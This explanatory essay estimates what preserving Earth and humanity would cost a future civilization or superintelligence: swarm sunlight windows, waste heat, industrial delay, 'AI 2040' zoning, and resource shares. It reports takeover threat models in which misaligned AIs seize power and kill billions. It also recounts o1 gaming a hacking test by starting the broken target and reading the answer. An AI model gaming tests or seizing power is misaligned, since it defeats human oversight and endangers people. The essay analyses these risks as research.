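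Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), expects the biosphere to freeze in this situation. That depends on the swarm's waste heat. Collectors with one-third efficiency would turn two-thirds of the energy they capture into heat, which they would have to radiate away as infrared. If they radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about 227 watts of infrared per square metre of its surface, nearly as much as the 240 watts of sunlight it absorbs now. The air would absorb much of this before it reached the ground, which would weaken the greenhouse effect, so the surface would probably still average below freezing. Earth would be completely dark, but far warmer than a planet with no source of heat.

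To prevent this, the swarm needs a gap much larger than 4.5 × 10^-10 of the sphere, which is Earth's share of the area. That figure treats the Sun as a point, but the Sun is over a hundred times as wide as the Earth. A gap that small would act like the hole in a pinhole camera, spreading an image of the Sun over a region far wider than the planet, and Earth would get about a thirty-thousandth of its normal light. For people on Earth to see the Sun's whole disc, a gap at Mercury's distance must be about 860,000 kilometres across, or 1.4 × 10^-5 of the sphere. Most of the light passing through it would miss the Earth, and collectors farther out could catch some of that light.

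The window also has to move relative to the collectors, because Earth takes a year to go round the Sun and collectors at Mercury's distance take only 88 days. A permanently empty belt all the way round would avoid this, but it would take up 0.7% of the sphere and rule out ordinary orbits, since every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit. A mirror held up by the pressure of sunlight could stay out of the belt, but it would have to weigh less than about 1.5 grams per square metre. The thinnest film that Armstrong and Sandberg suggest, a thousandth of a millimetre thick, would weigh about 8 grams per square metre if made of iron.

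It would be easier for collectors to turn edge-on whenever they pass between the Sun and the Earth. Each pass would last a few hours at most, and passes would be so rare that the average collector would be out of use for about seven minutes a year. Armstrong and Sandberg already expect their collectors to make small course corrections and to have plenty of energy for them, so turning edge-on would require little change to their design.

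If the swarm only left a window for sunlight, Earth would overheat, because it would get infrared from the rest of the swarm on top of its usual sunlight. Having 467 watts per square metre in place of 240 would raise its temperature by a factor of (467/240)^(1/4), or 1.18. Starting from 255 K, that is a warming of about 46 °C, before counting any feedbacks. To prevent this, the collectors would have to radiate their heat north and south, away from the plane of the planets' orbits, or something would have to shield Earth from it.

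A ring-shaped mirror could in principle shield Earth from the swarm's infrared. It would sit 1.5 million kilometres sunward of Earth, where an object can keep pace with the planet as it orbits the Sun. Sunlight would come through the hole in the middle, along with only about a tenth of a watt per square metre of the infrared. The swarm would look 45 degrees wide from Earth, so the mirror would have to be 1.3 million kilometres across, but its area would be only 3 parts in 100,000 of the swarm's.

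### A swarm outside Earth's orbit

Solar cells work badly when hot, so a swarm made of them would do better far from the Sun. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (2025), the physicist Ian Marius Peters finds that only a structure beyond Earth's orbit would keep the cells cool enough while leaving Earth a chance of supporting life. Earth would then be inside the swarm, which traps heat. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, a complete swarm at that distance would warm Earth by 140 °C.

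His compromise is a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. He told pv magazine that it would cover 22% of the sphere. It would turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3 °C, which he compares to the current course of global warming. He thinks people would need a way to control the planet's temperature. The swarm would need 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, about two-fifths of the mass of Mercury.

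If nobody could do better than this, living beside a swarm would mean giving up 96% of the Sun's output. The shortfall comes partly from how much material Peters thinks is available and partly from his choice of solar cells. Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors feed heat engines, which can run much hotter than solar cells. Still, Peters's result is a useful warning that the usual figure of half a billionth of the Sun's output applies to a swarm designed from the start with Earth in mind.

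| What the swarm forgoes | Share of the Sun's output | Share of the output of 4 × 10^20 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Only the light that strikes Earth | 4.5 × 10^-10 | 1.1 × 10^-30 |
| All light through a moving window | 1.4 × 10^-5 | 3 × 10^-26 |
| All light through a permanently empty belt | 0.7% | 2 × 10^-23 |
| Everything but the 4% in Peters's partial swarm | 96% | 2.4 × 10^-21 |

The four figures in the middle column differ by up to a factor of two billion. That difference would matter a great deal to an engineer, but all four are negligible compared with the reachable universe.

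Somebody would also have to maintain the window in the swarm that lets sunlight reach Earth. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) describes the astronomer Brian Lacki's work on what happens to a swarm after its builders are gone. Once the guidance systems fail, collisions can begin, and they would threaten the swarm surprisingly soon by astronomical standards. Dead collectors and debris would drift across the Sun as seen from Earth. A civilization could instead close the window and light the planet with lamps, using a few billionths of the Sun's output, but people would then depend on whoever ran the lamps.

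### Planet, shelters or uploads

Preserving the whole Earth takes more resources than other ways of keeping people alive. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, considers how many people would die if AI systems with goals their developers never intended seized effectively all power. He compares three ways such systems might keep people alive. They might preserve the Earth. They might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere but keep people alive in a shelter. Or they might scan people's brains and keep them only as uploads, persons whose minds run on computers.

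Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than one billionth of the resources the AIs could ever reach. Keeping people in shelters would take less than that, and keeping them as uploads would take even less, perhaps around one trillionth or lower.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had given a similar range two years earlier in a comment on Soares's post. Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humanity than by sparing it.

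A billionth is about 10^21 times Earth's share of starlight, so sunlight can't account for these estimates. Both men think the main loss would come from delay, because industry growing at full speed would ruin the Earth long before a swarm was finished, and holding it back would postpone everything else. Christiano calls this more important than the Dyson swarm and easier to believe in. The three options differ even more in power use than in Greenblatt's estimates. The table is based on assumed power needs of 10,000 watts for a person in a shelter, mostly to grow food under lamps, and 20 watts for an upload, the same as a brain.

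| What survives | Power needed (watts) | Share of the Sun's output | Greenblatt's estimate, including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The living planet | 1.7 × 10^17 | 4.5 × 10^-10 | under 10^-9 of all resources |
| People in shelters | 8 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^-13 | less than the planet |
| People as uploads | 1.6 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^-16 | about 10^-12, possibly less |

Keeping people as stored data would take even fewer resources. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the connections in a human brain would fill about 100 terabytes, and that a diamond made of two kinds of carbon atom could hold 5 × 10^22 bits per gram. At that density, records of all 8 billion people would fit in about 130 grams, though the people would not be living in any ordinary sense until somebody ran the records.

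The fact that human survival would take few resources is therefore less reassuring to anyone who loves the Earth. An AI with only a slight wish to preserve humanity has a reason to choose whichever option satisfies that wish with the fewest resources. In a LessWrong discussion of an essay by Yudkowsky, the forum writer Zack Davis argues that if AIs did devote a little to human preferences, uploads would look far more efficient than saving the physical planet. Greenblatt counts uploading as survival only for people who agree to it, or would agree after thinking it over, and as death for everyone else. Many people would surely refuse, and the option that uses the fewest resources would be worth nothing to them.

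### Bernard Arnault's 77 dollars

Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) is the best-known attack on the idea that Earth will be safe because sparing it would take few resources. He is responding to "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Many of them argue that the Solar System is so large that superintelligent machines will have no use for Earth and will leave it alone.

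Yudkowsky replies with a sum. Leaving a hole in the swarm for Earth would cost a superintelligence 4.5 × 10^-10 of its income. The same fraction of the 170 billion dollars owned by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77.18, and Arnault won't send you $77.18 just because he can easily afford it. (The sum uses the share of light that strikes the Earth. With the full window it would be about $2.3 million, which doesn't help the accelerationists.)

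Some people argue that humanity could pay for its sunlight instead, based on the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in the nineteenth century. Under this law, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's illustration, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. When the two countries specialize and trade, Freedonia gets the same meals for 25 hours of work instead of 26, and Sylvania for 45 instead of 50.

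The law compares trading with not trading, and assumes that both parties will go on existing. It doesn't establish whether the weaker party's work is worth more than the land and sunlight that keep that party alive. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but many could no longer earn the cost of their hay. Yudkowsky compares selling our labour to a superintelligence with trying to get $77 from Arnault for a single cookie. Even if the cookie were worth $77 to him, he could buy one for less elsewhere.

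The essay then explains why a superintelligence would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky's simple answer is that if an AI settled for one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that made it would regard it as a failure and build another. Training a system to solve hard problems also tends to make it persistent. His example is o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. During a hacking test, the program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, and the model found a way to start it and read out the answer. He adds that a lazy AI might well build a successor that isn't lazy, to avoid doing the work itself.

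These points about motivation are much more open to dispute than the arithmetic. Yudkowsky concludes from the arithmetic only that the Solar System's large size doesn't imply that superintelligences that don't care about us will leave us alone. He says explicitly that he isn't claiming Arnault has never done any good. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie, but whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wanted one.

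The essay accepts that sparing humanity would take few of a superintelligence's resources, and Yudkowsky uses this against his opponents. Human bodies need so little power that a superintelligence that wanted to keep us alive could have done it in a far smaller Solar System. One that did not want to would not spare us just because the Sun is large. For other reasons, Yudkowsky is very pessimistic about whether a superintelligence would want to keep us alive.

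### Caring a little

Several readers thought Arnault was a bad example. In the LessWrong discussion, Davis points out that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so it would have been correct to guess that a man that rich would spare a little for the less fortunate. Another reader objects that Earth would be asking to keep something it already has. On this view, we are more like the founder of a small company that Arnault took over and made enormously profitable. The founder now asks for $77 a year to avoid starving, and a human billionaire would probably agree.

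Someone in the same discussion replied by asking why a superintelligence should pick humans out of everything it might be generous to. Later generations of AI would have predecessors too, each with some claim to gratitude, and humans did little to preserve the Neanderthals or the many species they drove to extinction. This is a weak argument about resources, because a civilization with the whole endowment could make about 10^30 grants the size of Earth's sunlight before running out. It is stronger as an argument about attention, because a mind that could easily spare the resources for any one of a trillion kindnesses might never think of the one we need.

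Christiano thinks it quite likely that AIs would care slightly about humans. In his reply to Soares, he notes that one trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than this on causes such as helping people they mostly don't care about or honoring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. The preferences of real minds seem to be messy, and a mind could come to care a little about the civilization that created it in many ways. He argues that the resources to be gained are so small that even a minute preference for or against our survival would outweigh them. He still gives an AI takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, mostly through wars between AIs, violence during the takeover, or AIs that want something incompatible with human life.

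Soares answers that his post was only about an AI with no concern for us. He thinks getting an AI to care about us even slightly, and to keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as getting it to share all our values. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a bit about something *resembling* humans, but he would expect that AI to build an improved imitation and let the real humans die.

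Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AIs which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because somebody else, such as aliens they met later, would reward them for it. He thinks a small motive would have about a 20% chance of failing to save us, so the chance that one exists and is enough is roughly 70%. After adjusting for the possibility of stronger motives and adding deaths from the takeover itself, he expects about half of all living people to die. One reader who finds the structure of Greenblatt's argument reasonable puts the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15%. Nobody has data on the motives of superintelligences, so these figures are two thoughtful people's judgments.

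Even if an AI cares about humans, it may not give them a share of its resources. Its concern may instead limit how much it would give up to help them. If an AI would pay at most one dollar to save you and the rescue costs two, it won't save you. So an AI that cares about humans "one part in a million" may not give them a millionth of what it has, as people tend to assume.

The reader who doubted Greenblatt's 85% gives an example of an AI that would leave Earth its sunlight but never give humans a star. The AI loses 1 point for every person it kills, gains 10 for each star it gives to humans and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. It would lose 8 billion points by killing everybody, and Earth's sunlight is worth less than a millionth of a point to it, so it lets the sunlight through. However many stars it owns, it gains more by using each one itself than by giving it to humans.

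The same AI is much less safe to live with if keeping people alive delays its expansion. With 4 × 10^20 stars within reach, it stands to gain 4 × 10^23 points, and the 8 billion points for keeping everyone alive are only 2 × 10^-14 of that. It would accept a delay that lost it less than this fraction, which is a fiftieth of a trillionth. If the delay lost it even a trillionth of the endowment, or 400 billion points, it would let everyone die. In a larger universe, our share is smaller and every delay loses more points, and this AI, like the believer in hedonium whom Häggström criticized, counts only absolute amounts.

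Greenblatt lists other reasons why slight concern might not protect the Earth. An AI may be impatient, and so mind a month's delay far more than the resulting loss of galaxies would suggest. Several AIs may be racing one another, in which case any that stops to protect the Earth falls behind. Or an AI may never get round to it. People and organizations are notoriously bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their main business, though Greenblatt thinks AIs running a vast industrial expansion might be better at it. Christiano adds that an AI might want the Earth in particular, perhaps for a giant data centre. That aim would conflict directly with saving the Earth, so Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's argument that generosity takes few resources wouldn't apply.

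The share is so small that a civilization that let the Earth go dark could not claim it needed the light. Any mind that weighs its losses as fractions of the whole would need only the slightest wish to keep us. A mind that counts in stars would not be persuaded by the small fraction, because one billionth of the endowment is 400 billion stars, more than the Milky Way is usually thought to contain. The share matters most if people are the ones deciding, since they already want a living Earth, and the window and the mirror together would take less than one ten-thousandth of a single star's output and collecting area.

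## Slowing industry so that Earth stays livable

A reservation can use up time as well as matter and energy. Even if Earth kept all its sunlight, it could become uninhabitable if industry on its surface grew fast enough. Keeping the planet livable would mean slowing that industry, which might delay the first probes.

### Nine doublings

The main danger is heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the heat from humanity's present energy use at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the planet's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air have an effect of 2.7 watts. To find out what happens if energy use keeps growing, they use a version of the earlier warming formula that also works for large changes:

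ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + added heat / absorbed sunlight)^(1/4) − 1].

T₀ is the average surface temperature today, 288 K or 15 °C, and the absorbed sunlight is about 240 watts per square metre.

The table applies the formula to three warming thresholds, starting from today's energy use. At about 6 °C of warming, some ecological models predict a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At about 42 °C, so much water vapour rises into the upper atmosphere that the planet may lose its oceans to space. The third threshold is the "Kelvin limit" from *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), where waste heat brings the surface to the boiling point of water.

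| Warming | Added heat (watts per square metre) | Doublings from today | Time at 2% growth a year | Time if energy use doubles every year | Time if it doubles every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 20 | 9 | 315 years | 9 years | 18 weeks |
| 42 °C | 170 | 12 | 420 years | 12 years | 24 weeks |
| 85 °C (boiling) | 430 | 13.4 | 470 years | 13 years | 27 weeks |

After more than three centuries of growth at 2% a year, roughly the average since 1800, fewer than five doublings would separate the first serious harm from boiling seas. The formula leaves out feedbacks, so the real limits would come sooner. Switching to ground-based solar power would allow fewer than two more doublings, because even perfectly black panels add heat equal to 30% of the power they collect.

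The world extracts about 100 billion tonnes of material a year. If mining doubled nine times along with energy use, it would dig up enough rock each year to cover all dry land 13 centimetres deep. Dust, acid runoff and toxic metals would presumably make many places unlivable before heat did.

Whether this is urgent depends on how fast machines could multiply. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that a system that could do every remote job could also operate a robot, so automated physical work should follow automated office work. Robots would then build the factories that build robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) suggests that such an economy would double in two years, since American manufacturing produces about half the value of its own equipment each year. Better management by AI might shorten that to one year.

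A second estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but the need to build new factories raises the doubling time to about a year. Forethought bases its estimate of the eventual limit on animals, since they are machines that copy themselves and have brains. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies in days. Forethought describes its estimates as rough, and how fast fruit flies breed is weak evidence of how fast heavy industry could grow. But even a one-year doubling time would bring the 6 °C threshold within a decade.

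### A month or a year

A civilization that limited industry on Earth could continue growing in space. The delay would come from any difference in speed between the two:

delay = doublings given up on Earth × (doubling time in space − doubling time on Earth).

Limiting industry on Earth would cause no delay if industry grew as fast in space as on the ground. Suppose people allowed no more than 1 watt of added heat per square metre. They would give up nearly nine doublings on the ground, compared with letting industry grow until the seas boiled. If those doublings happened in space instead, a month's delay would mean that each took three and a half days longer than on the ground, and a year's delay would mean six weeks longer. Machines that could tolerate a red-hot planet might manage another seven doublings on the ground, and giving those up too would not quite double the delay.

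Christiano's guess is that keeping Earth livable would slow expansion by more like a month than a year. He says the delay is hard to work out because it depends on the dynamics of the singularity, the period when AI rapidly improves itself and the economy. On the view he associates with MIRI, which he finds implausible, the delay would be hours or days, because the formula gives a very short delay if each doubling takes minutes or hours. Christiano also says that the energy an AI could gain by burning the biosphere for fuel is a rounding error. All living matter holds roughly 2 × 10^22 joules, about thirty years of humanity's present energy use, but the Sun gives off as much in a twenty-thousandth of a second.

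Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives an estimate close to Christiano's, that the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year. Neither shows a calculation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

Less optimistic engineering assumptions easily give a longer delay. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the first square kilometre of panels on Mercury, where sunlight is almost seven times as strong as at Earth, supplies 3 billion watts. A tenth of that power goes to lifting rock off the planet, which takes nine million joules per kilogram, so it can lift 33 kilograms every second. Over five years that adds up to 5 million tonnes. If half of it becomes collectors, they cover about 670 square kilometres. The swarm therefore grows 670-fold in each five-year cycle, or doubles every six and a half months. Making up the nine Earth doublings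 at this pace would delay expansion by less than five years, even if they would have taken no time on Earth.

With today's factories, and with industry in space doubling every year, the delay would be at most nine years. It could last centuries only if industry in space grew barely faster than the world economy does now, and a civilization growing that slowly would be in no danger of overheating the Earth soon.

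### What a year of waiting loses

Ord calculates that the radius of the affectable universe, 16.5 billion light years, shrinks by about one light year per year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the fraction lost is three times the fractional change in the radius:

3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10^9) = 1.8 × 10^-10 per year,

or about one part in 5 billion. That amounts to three galaxies a year. A slower fleet has a smaller sphere to lose from, but the proportion is almost the same for any constant speed above 2% of light speed.

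A month's delay loses 1.5 × 10^-11 of the reachable universe, a twelfth of the yearly loss. Earth's sunlight is 1.1 × 10^-30 of the output of 4 × 10^20 stars, so a month's delay loses about 10^19 times as much as leaving Earth its sunlight for good. Leaving Earth that sunlight loses only as much as a delay of about a fifth of a trillionth of a second, and giving existing humans the whole Sun loses as much as a delay of less than half a thousandth of a second. Almost all of the loss from keeping Earth livable therefore comes from the delay.

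| Delay | Where the figure comes from | Share of the endowment lost | Stars lost, out of 4 × 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Christiano's lower estimate of what sparing us takes, a trillionth | 10^-12 | 400 million |
| 1 month | Christiano's guess for keeping Earth livable | 1.5 × 10^-11 | 6 billion |
| 1 year | Greenblatt's "very likely" maximum | 1.8 × 10^-10 | 73 billion |
| 4.7 years | Nine doublings at Armstrong and Sandberg's pace | 8.5 × 10^-10 | 340 billion |
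| 1 million years | Ord's example | 2 × 10^-4 | 7 × 10^16 |

The figure in the fourth row is just under a billionth, so even the Mercury plan's slow engineering stays within the limit that Greenblatt and Christiano both give.

Stars also keep burning while nobody uses their light. The Sun has about 5 billion years left, so a year of waiting wastes one part in 5 billion of its remaining output, which happens to match the loss from expansion. A civilization that lived on starlight might lose around twice the share in the table. One that could extract energy directly from matter would lose far less this way, since stars turn only a small fraction of their mass into light.

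Ord thinks these proportions mean there is no need to rush. Waiting a year would be worth it if it improved the speed of spacecraft, the chance of surviving until launch or the quality of what people built in each galaxy by as little as one part in 5 billion. Waiting 50 million years would lose 1% of the reachable universe. In absolute terms, the loss is thousands of stars every second, which he says is beyond normal comprehension, but he thinks the relative scale is what matters for most purposes.

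The imaginary AI in the last section, which gained points for every star, would disagree, since it would wait only about an hour to save everybody. Delay also matters much more in a race with a rival, where a few days can decide who gets the galaxies at all.

### Mercury as the building site

Most of the delay exists only if wrecking the Earth would speed up the launch. But even an industry that had taken over the whole planet couldn't launch the fleet by itself in any reasonable time. A Dyson swarm could supply the energy for all of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes in six hours, but collecting that much energy from all the sunlight that strikes the Earth would take more than 250,000 years. Reactors could provide power faster, but the Earth would have to radiate their waste heat into space. If machines let the surface reach 1,000 K, hot enough to glow red, it would radiate 3 × 10^19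 watts. Even if the waste heat only equalled the energy given to the probes, the launches would take 1,500 years.

Building quickly therefore requires building in space, and ruining Earth would at most allow a larger first shipment. At the pace of the Mercury plan, doubling that shipment would bring everything forward by about six months, and making it a thousand times as large would bring everything forward by a little over five years.

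The Quantum Milkman's *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* criticizes Armstrong and Sandberg's plan because of the heat it would produce. By the plan's own figures, lifting most of the planet in the last four years takes about 10^22 watts, and refining and losses take nine times as much. If all of that heat were released on Mercury, the surface would have to be over 12,000 K to radiate it away, about twice as hot as the surface of the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg do mention the problem of cooling the core, and their refineries could work in orbit, but the last stage still looks much too fast.

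This doesn't seem to bring back the case for building on Earth, because the launches don't require a finished swarm. Suppose the miners worked only as fast as they could while keeping Mercury's surface at 1,000 K. Growth from the first square kilometre would reach this limit after about sixteen years, and the miners could then add five millionths of a full swarm each year. After another seventeen years, the collectors would have gathered enough energy for every launch, with less than a ten-thousandth of the swarm complete. The total of 33 years is close to the 31 that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for dismantling all of Mercury.

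Mercury may not be the best source of material anyway. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* replicates their model and calls disassembling Mercury unlikely. It also tries other strategies, such as using asteroids and placing the swarm closer to the Sun. Asteroids have almost no gravity, so lifting material off them generates very little heat. If the collectors were iron films a thousandth of a millimetre thick, the film for a complete swarm at Mercury's distance would take about a seventh of the asteroid belt's mass, though much of the belt isn't iron.

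People or machines on Earth would still have to build and launch the first solar panels, mining robots and refinery. At 10 kilograms per square metre, a square kilometre of panels weighs 10,000 tonnes. A very large rocket burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane to put roughly 100 tonnes into orbit, and most of a cargo bound for Mercury would be fuel for the trip. Even so, a thousand such launches would use only as much energy as the world now uses in about forty minutes. Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could plausibly set up a small mining operation on Mercury with present technology, at great expense.

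Earth would probably keep supplying the colony with computer chips for some years, since they weigh little and the factories that make them depend on thousands of specialized suppliers. It would also host the research. The simplest direct route to Mercury takes about three and a half months, though NASA's Messenger probe took six and a half years because it used repeated planetary flybys to save fuel. The journey would take just as long if industry ruined Earth, so keeping Earth livable does not add this travel time.

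If industry moves off the planet early, a reasonable guess for the delay is a month, and it could be zero. A delay of several years would require industry to grow very fast on Earth but slowly in space. That would be hard to sustain for long, because the robots that made industry grow so fast on Earth would soon be working in space too.

### Industrial zones in "AI 2040"

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote with five others, describes a world that limits industry in roughly this way. It recommends that the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and delay its arrival until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the scenario's release on July 9, 2026. *AI 2040* presents the scenario, "Plan A", as a recommendation and not a forecast, but it does predict that the effects it describes would follow if governments adopted the plan.

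In the scenario, the world has three kinds of territory by 2036. Industrial special economic zones look like a gigantic strip mine beside a factory the size of a city, with many robots and no people. "Arcologies" are huge towers of homes and shops surrounded by nature. The other 99% of the world is a preserve, where places such as Paris and Yosemite look much as they did in 2025. The robot economy is moving most of its activity into space, which protects the environment and historic places.

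The zones are mainly a security measure. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains that uncontrolled growth could start a new arms race and that people could turn the new technology into weapons. All parties therefore restrict AI-assisted growth to places they can monitor. He treats keeping 200-storey factories out of people's back yards as a bonus. He expects the economy to grow by double- or even triple-digit percentages each year despite the restrictions.

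Factories confined to a small area would still heat the whole planet. One percent of the dry land is 1.5 million square kilometres, about the size of Mongolia. Solar panels covering that area at one-third efficiency would supply about four times the world's present energy use, enough for just over two doublings. Reactors in the same zones could supply much more, but an economy that doubled its energy use every year would pass 1 watt of added heat per square metre in less than five years. The preserves would then warm up along with everywhere else. The scenario therefore requires the move into space, and the zones would also need a limit on heat, whatever their area.

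*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a post that discusses the three territories, questions how the world would get to 99%. Protected areas now cover about 18% of the land, and governments are struggling to reach 30% by 2030. The post considers two routes. People might leave for the arcologies because there was no work elsewhere, but then roofs would fall in and paths would grow over, since old towns and national parks need constant upkeep. Alternatively, governments might negotiate which places to preserve, but no existing organization could handle a job of that size. Leaving the choice to the market would probably favour rich neighbourhoods. The author also doubts that AI could take over the upkeep, because much of the knowledge is local and unwritten.

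One answer from readers of the post is that farming occupies most of the land people use, and cheap electricity and labour could move much of it indoors. One reader expects early superintelligent AI to need at most 1% of the planet's surface, and probably much less. Another thinks zoning rules already keep building in most inhabited places so slow, compared with the zones, that those places are effectively preserves. The author replied that a town with far more tourists needs new infrastructure, which changes its character, and that designing arcologies to escape planning law is risky because that law exists to protect public goods.

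The objection about upkeep seems the easiest to answer, since an economy with billions of capable robots could spare some to mend roofs, and the people who know how to care for a place could teach them. Who decides is a harder question. In the scenario, one of the reader's relatives gets a huge payment for land inside an industrial zone, and the post raises the question of what happens to people who refuse to sell. At average population density, zones covering 1% of the world's land would contain about 80 million people. Planners could avoid nearly all of them by choosing sparsely populated desert. The Sahara alone is six times the area required, though its few million inhabitants would still have reason to ask for a veto.

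## One ten-thousandth of all resources for humans

A million watts for everyone and sunlight for the Earth are fixed amounts, so they take a smaller share of a larger universe. A civilization could instead give humans a fixed share, so that the amount they receive depends on the total. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, compare three policies for dividing resources by share. One gives everything to humans. Another gives everything to "super-beneficiaries", beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human can. The third gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

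### Super-beneficiaries

The idea comes from an objection to utilitarianism that the philosopher Robert Nozick made in 1974. He imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it, so maximizing total well-being would mean sacrificing everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom use a politer name because they think such beings could exist as minds running on computers.

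One reason is that digital minds could run on few resources. They don't need housing or medicine. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Fast hardware could also let a mind experience thousands of years in one calendar year.

Digital minds might also feel more pleasure than humans do. Hunger and boredom limit human pleasures, and Shulman and Bostrom suspect that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, since a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing and no single meal matters that much. An engineer designing a mind could ignore these limits. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, the engineer could even build a mind whose only wish, that at least fourteen stars exist, is already satisfied, though some philosophers would not count so odd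 a wish.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post for the consultancy Arb Research, casts doubt on several of these routes. A mind that never got bored might repeat one pleasure forever, which would be a poor life on any view that values a balance of different goods. Shulman and Bostrom also list ease of copying as a route, but having more minds doesn't make any of them more efficient. Still, their conclusion needs only one route to work, and low running costs seem the least controversial.

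A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, would prefer to give super-beneficiaries everything. If well-being is proportional to resources, giving them 99.99% and humans the rest is 99.99% as good, plus whatever well-being the humans get from their share. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find this split at least 90% as desirable as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the world so rich. They therefore recommend making the split more likely and both extremes less likely. Like Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's epsilon-magnanimity, the split would hedge against moral error. It would also give rival groups less to fight over.

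A ten-thousandth is far more generous than the earlier reservations. It is about 2 × 10^27 times the million-watt one, and setting it aside for humans loses as much of the endowment as a delay of about 550,000 years. Häggström's complaint about fractions applies here too, because if the endowment could support 10^58 emulated lives, as Bostrom estimated, the humans' part could have supported 10^54 of them.

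### Five trillion watts or five million stars

Each person's share depends on which resources the civilization divides. A ten-thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10^22 watts, or almost 5 trillion watts for each of 8 billion people. With the most efficient technology, one person's share would be enough to give the whole present population a decent life. People would have to use nearly all of this power away from Earth, because the total is over 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the planet.

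A ten-thousandth of 4 × 10^20 stars is 4 × 10^16 stars, or 5 million each.

| What the civilization divides | Each person's part if humans get everything | Each person's part if humans get 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's output | 4.8 × 10^16 watts | 4.8 × 10^12 watts |
| 4 × 10^20 stars | 50 billion stars (1.9 × 10^37 watts) | 5 million stars (1.9 × 10^33 watts) |

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests several minimum levels for humanity's share. The minimum with the most support is a "fantastically good life" for everybody. A weaker case supports giving each person a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, or 400,000 stars. The weakest case supports giving present humanity as a whole a significant fraction, such as 10%, or 5 billion stars per person.

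### Three ways of valuing the same split

The 99.99% and 90% figures show that a share of resources can differ from a share of value. For the utilitarian the two are equal, as they were for Bostrom's hedonist. But if extra resources matter less and less to people who already have a lot, humans would give up 99.99% of resources and perhaps only a tenth of the value.

One can give "90% as desirable" an exact meaning by asking which gambles a person would accept. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* measures the value of whole futures in this way. Suppose everyone starts with 2,500 watts, roughly today's world average. The split is 90% as good as having everything if a person is indifferent between the split for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of everything and a 10% chance of staying at 2,500 watts. In symbols, the fraction of the possible gain that the split provides is

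[v(split) − v(today)] / [v(everything) − v(today)],

where v is the value a person gets from a given amount of power. The answer depends almost entirely on the shape of v.

**Bounded value** approaches a ceiling. A simple example is v = w / (w + k), where w is a person's power in watts and k is the power that gets them halfway to the ceiling. If k is a million watts, 0.01% of the Sun's output, shared among everyone, gives people all but two ten-millionths of the possible gain. With 5 million stars each, the shortfall is far too small to matter. Even if a person needed the output of 550,000 stars to get halfway, 5 million stars would provide 90% of the possible gain.

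**Logarithmic value** rises by the same amount each time a person's resources multiply by ten. Going from 2,500 watts to 50 billion stars takes 33.9 such steps. Going to 5 million stars, a ten-thousandth as many, takes 29.9 steps, or 88% of the total. If there is only the Sun to divide, a ten-thousandth of it gives 9.3 steps out of 13.3, or 70%. Cutting resources to a ten-thousandth always loses four steps, which is a larger share of the total when the total is smaller.

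**Linear value** doubles whenever resources double. The split then gives humans 0.01% of the possible gain, however large the total is.

| How value depends on resources | Gain from 0.01% of the Sun's output | Gain from 0.01% of 4 × 10^20 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, halfway at a million watts | over 99.9999% | almost exactly 100% |
| Logarithmic | 70% | 88% |
| Linear | 0.01% | 0.01% |

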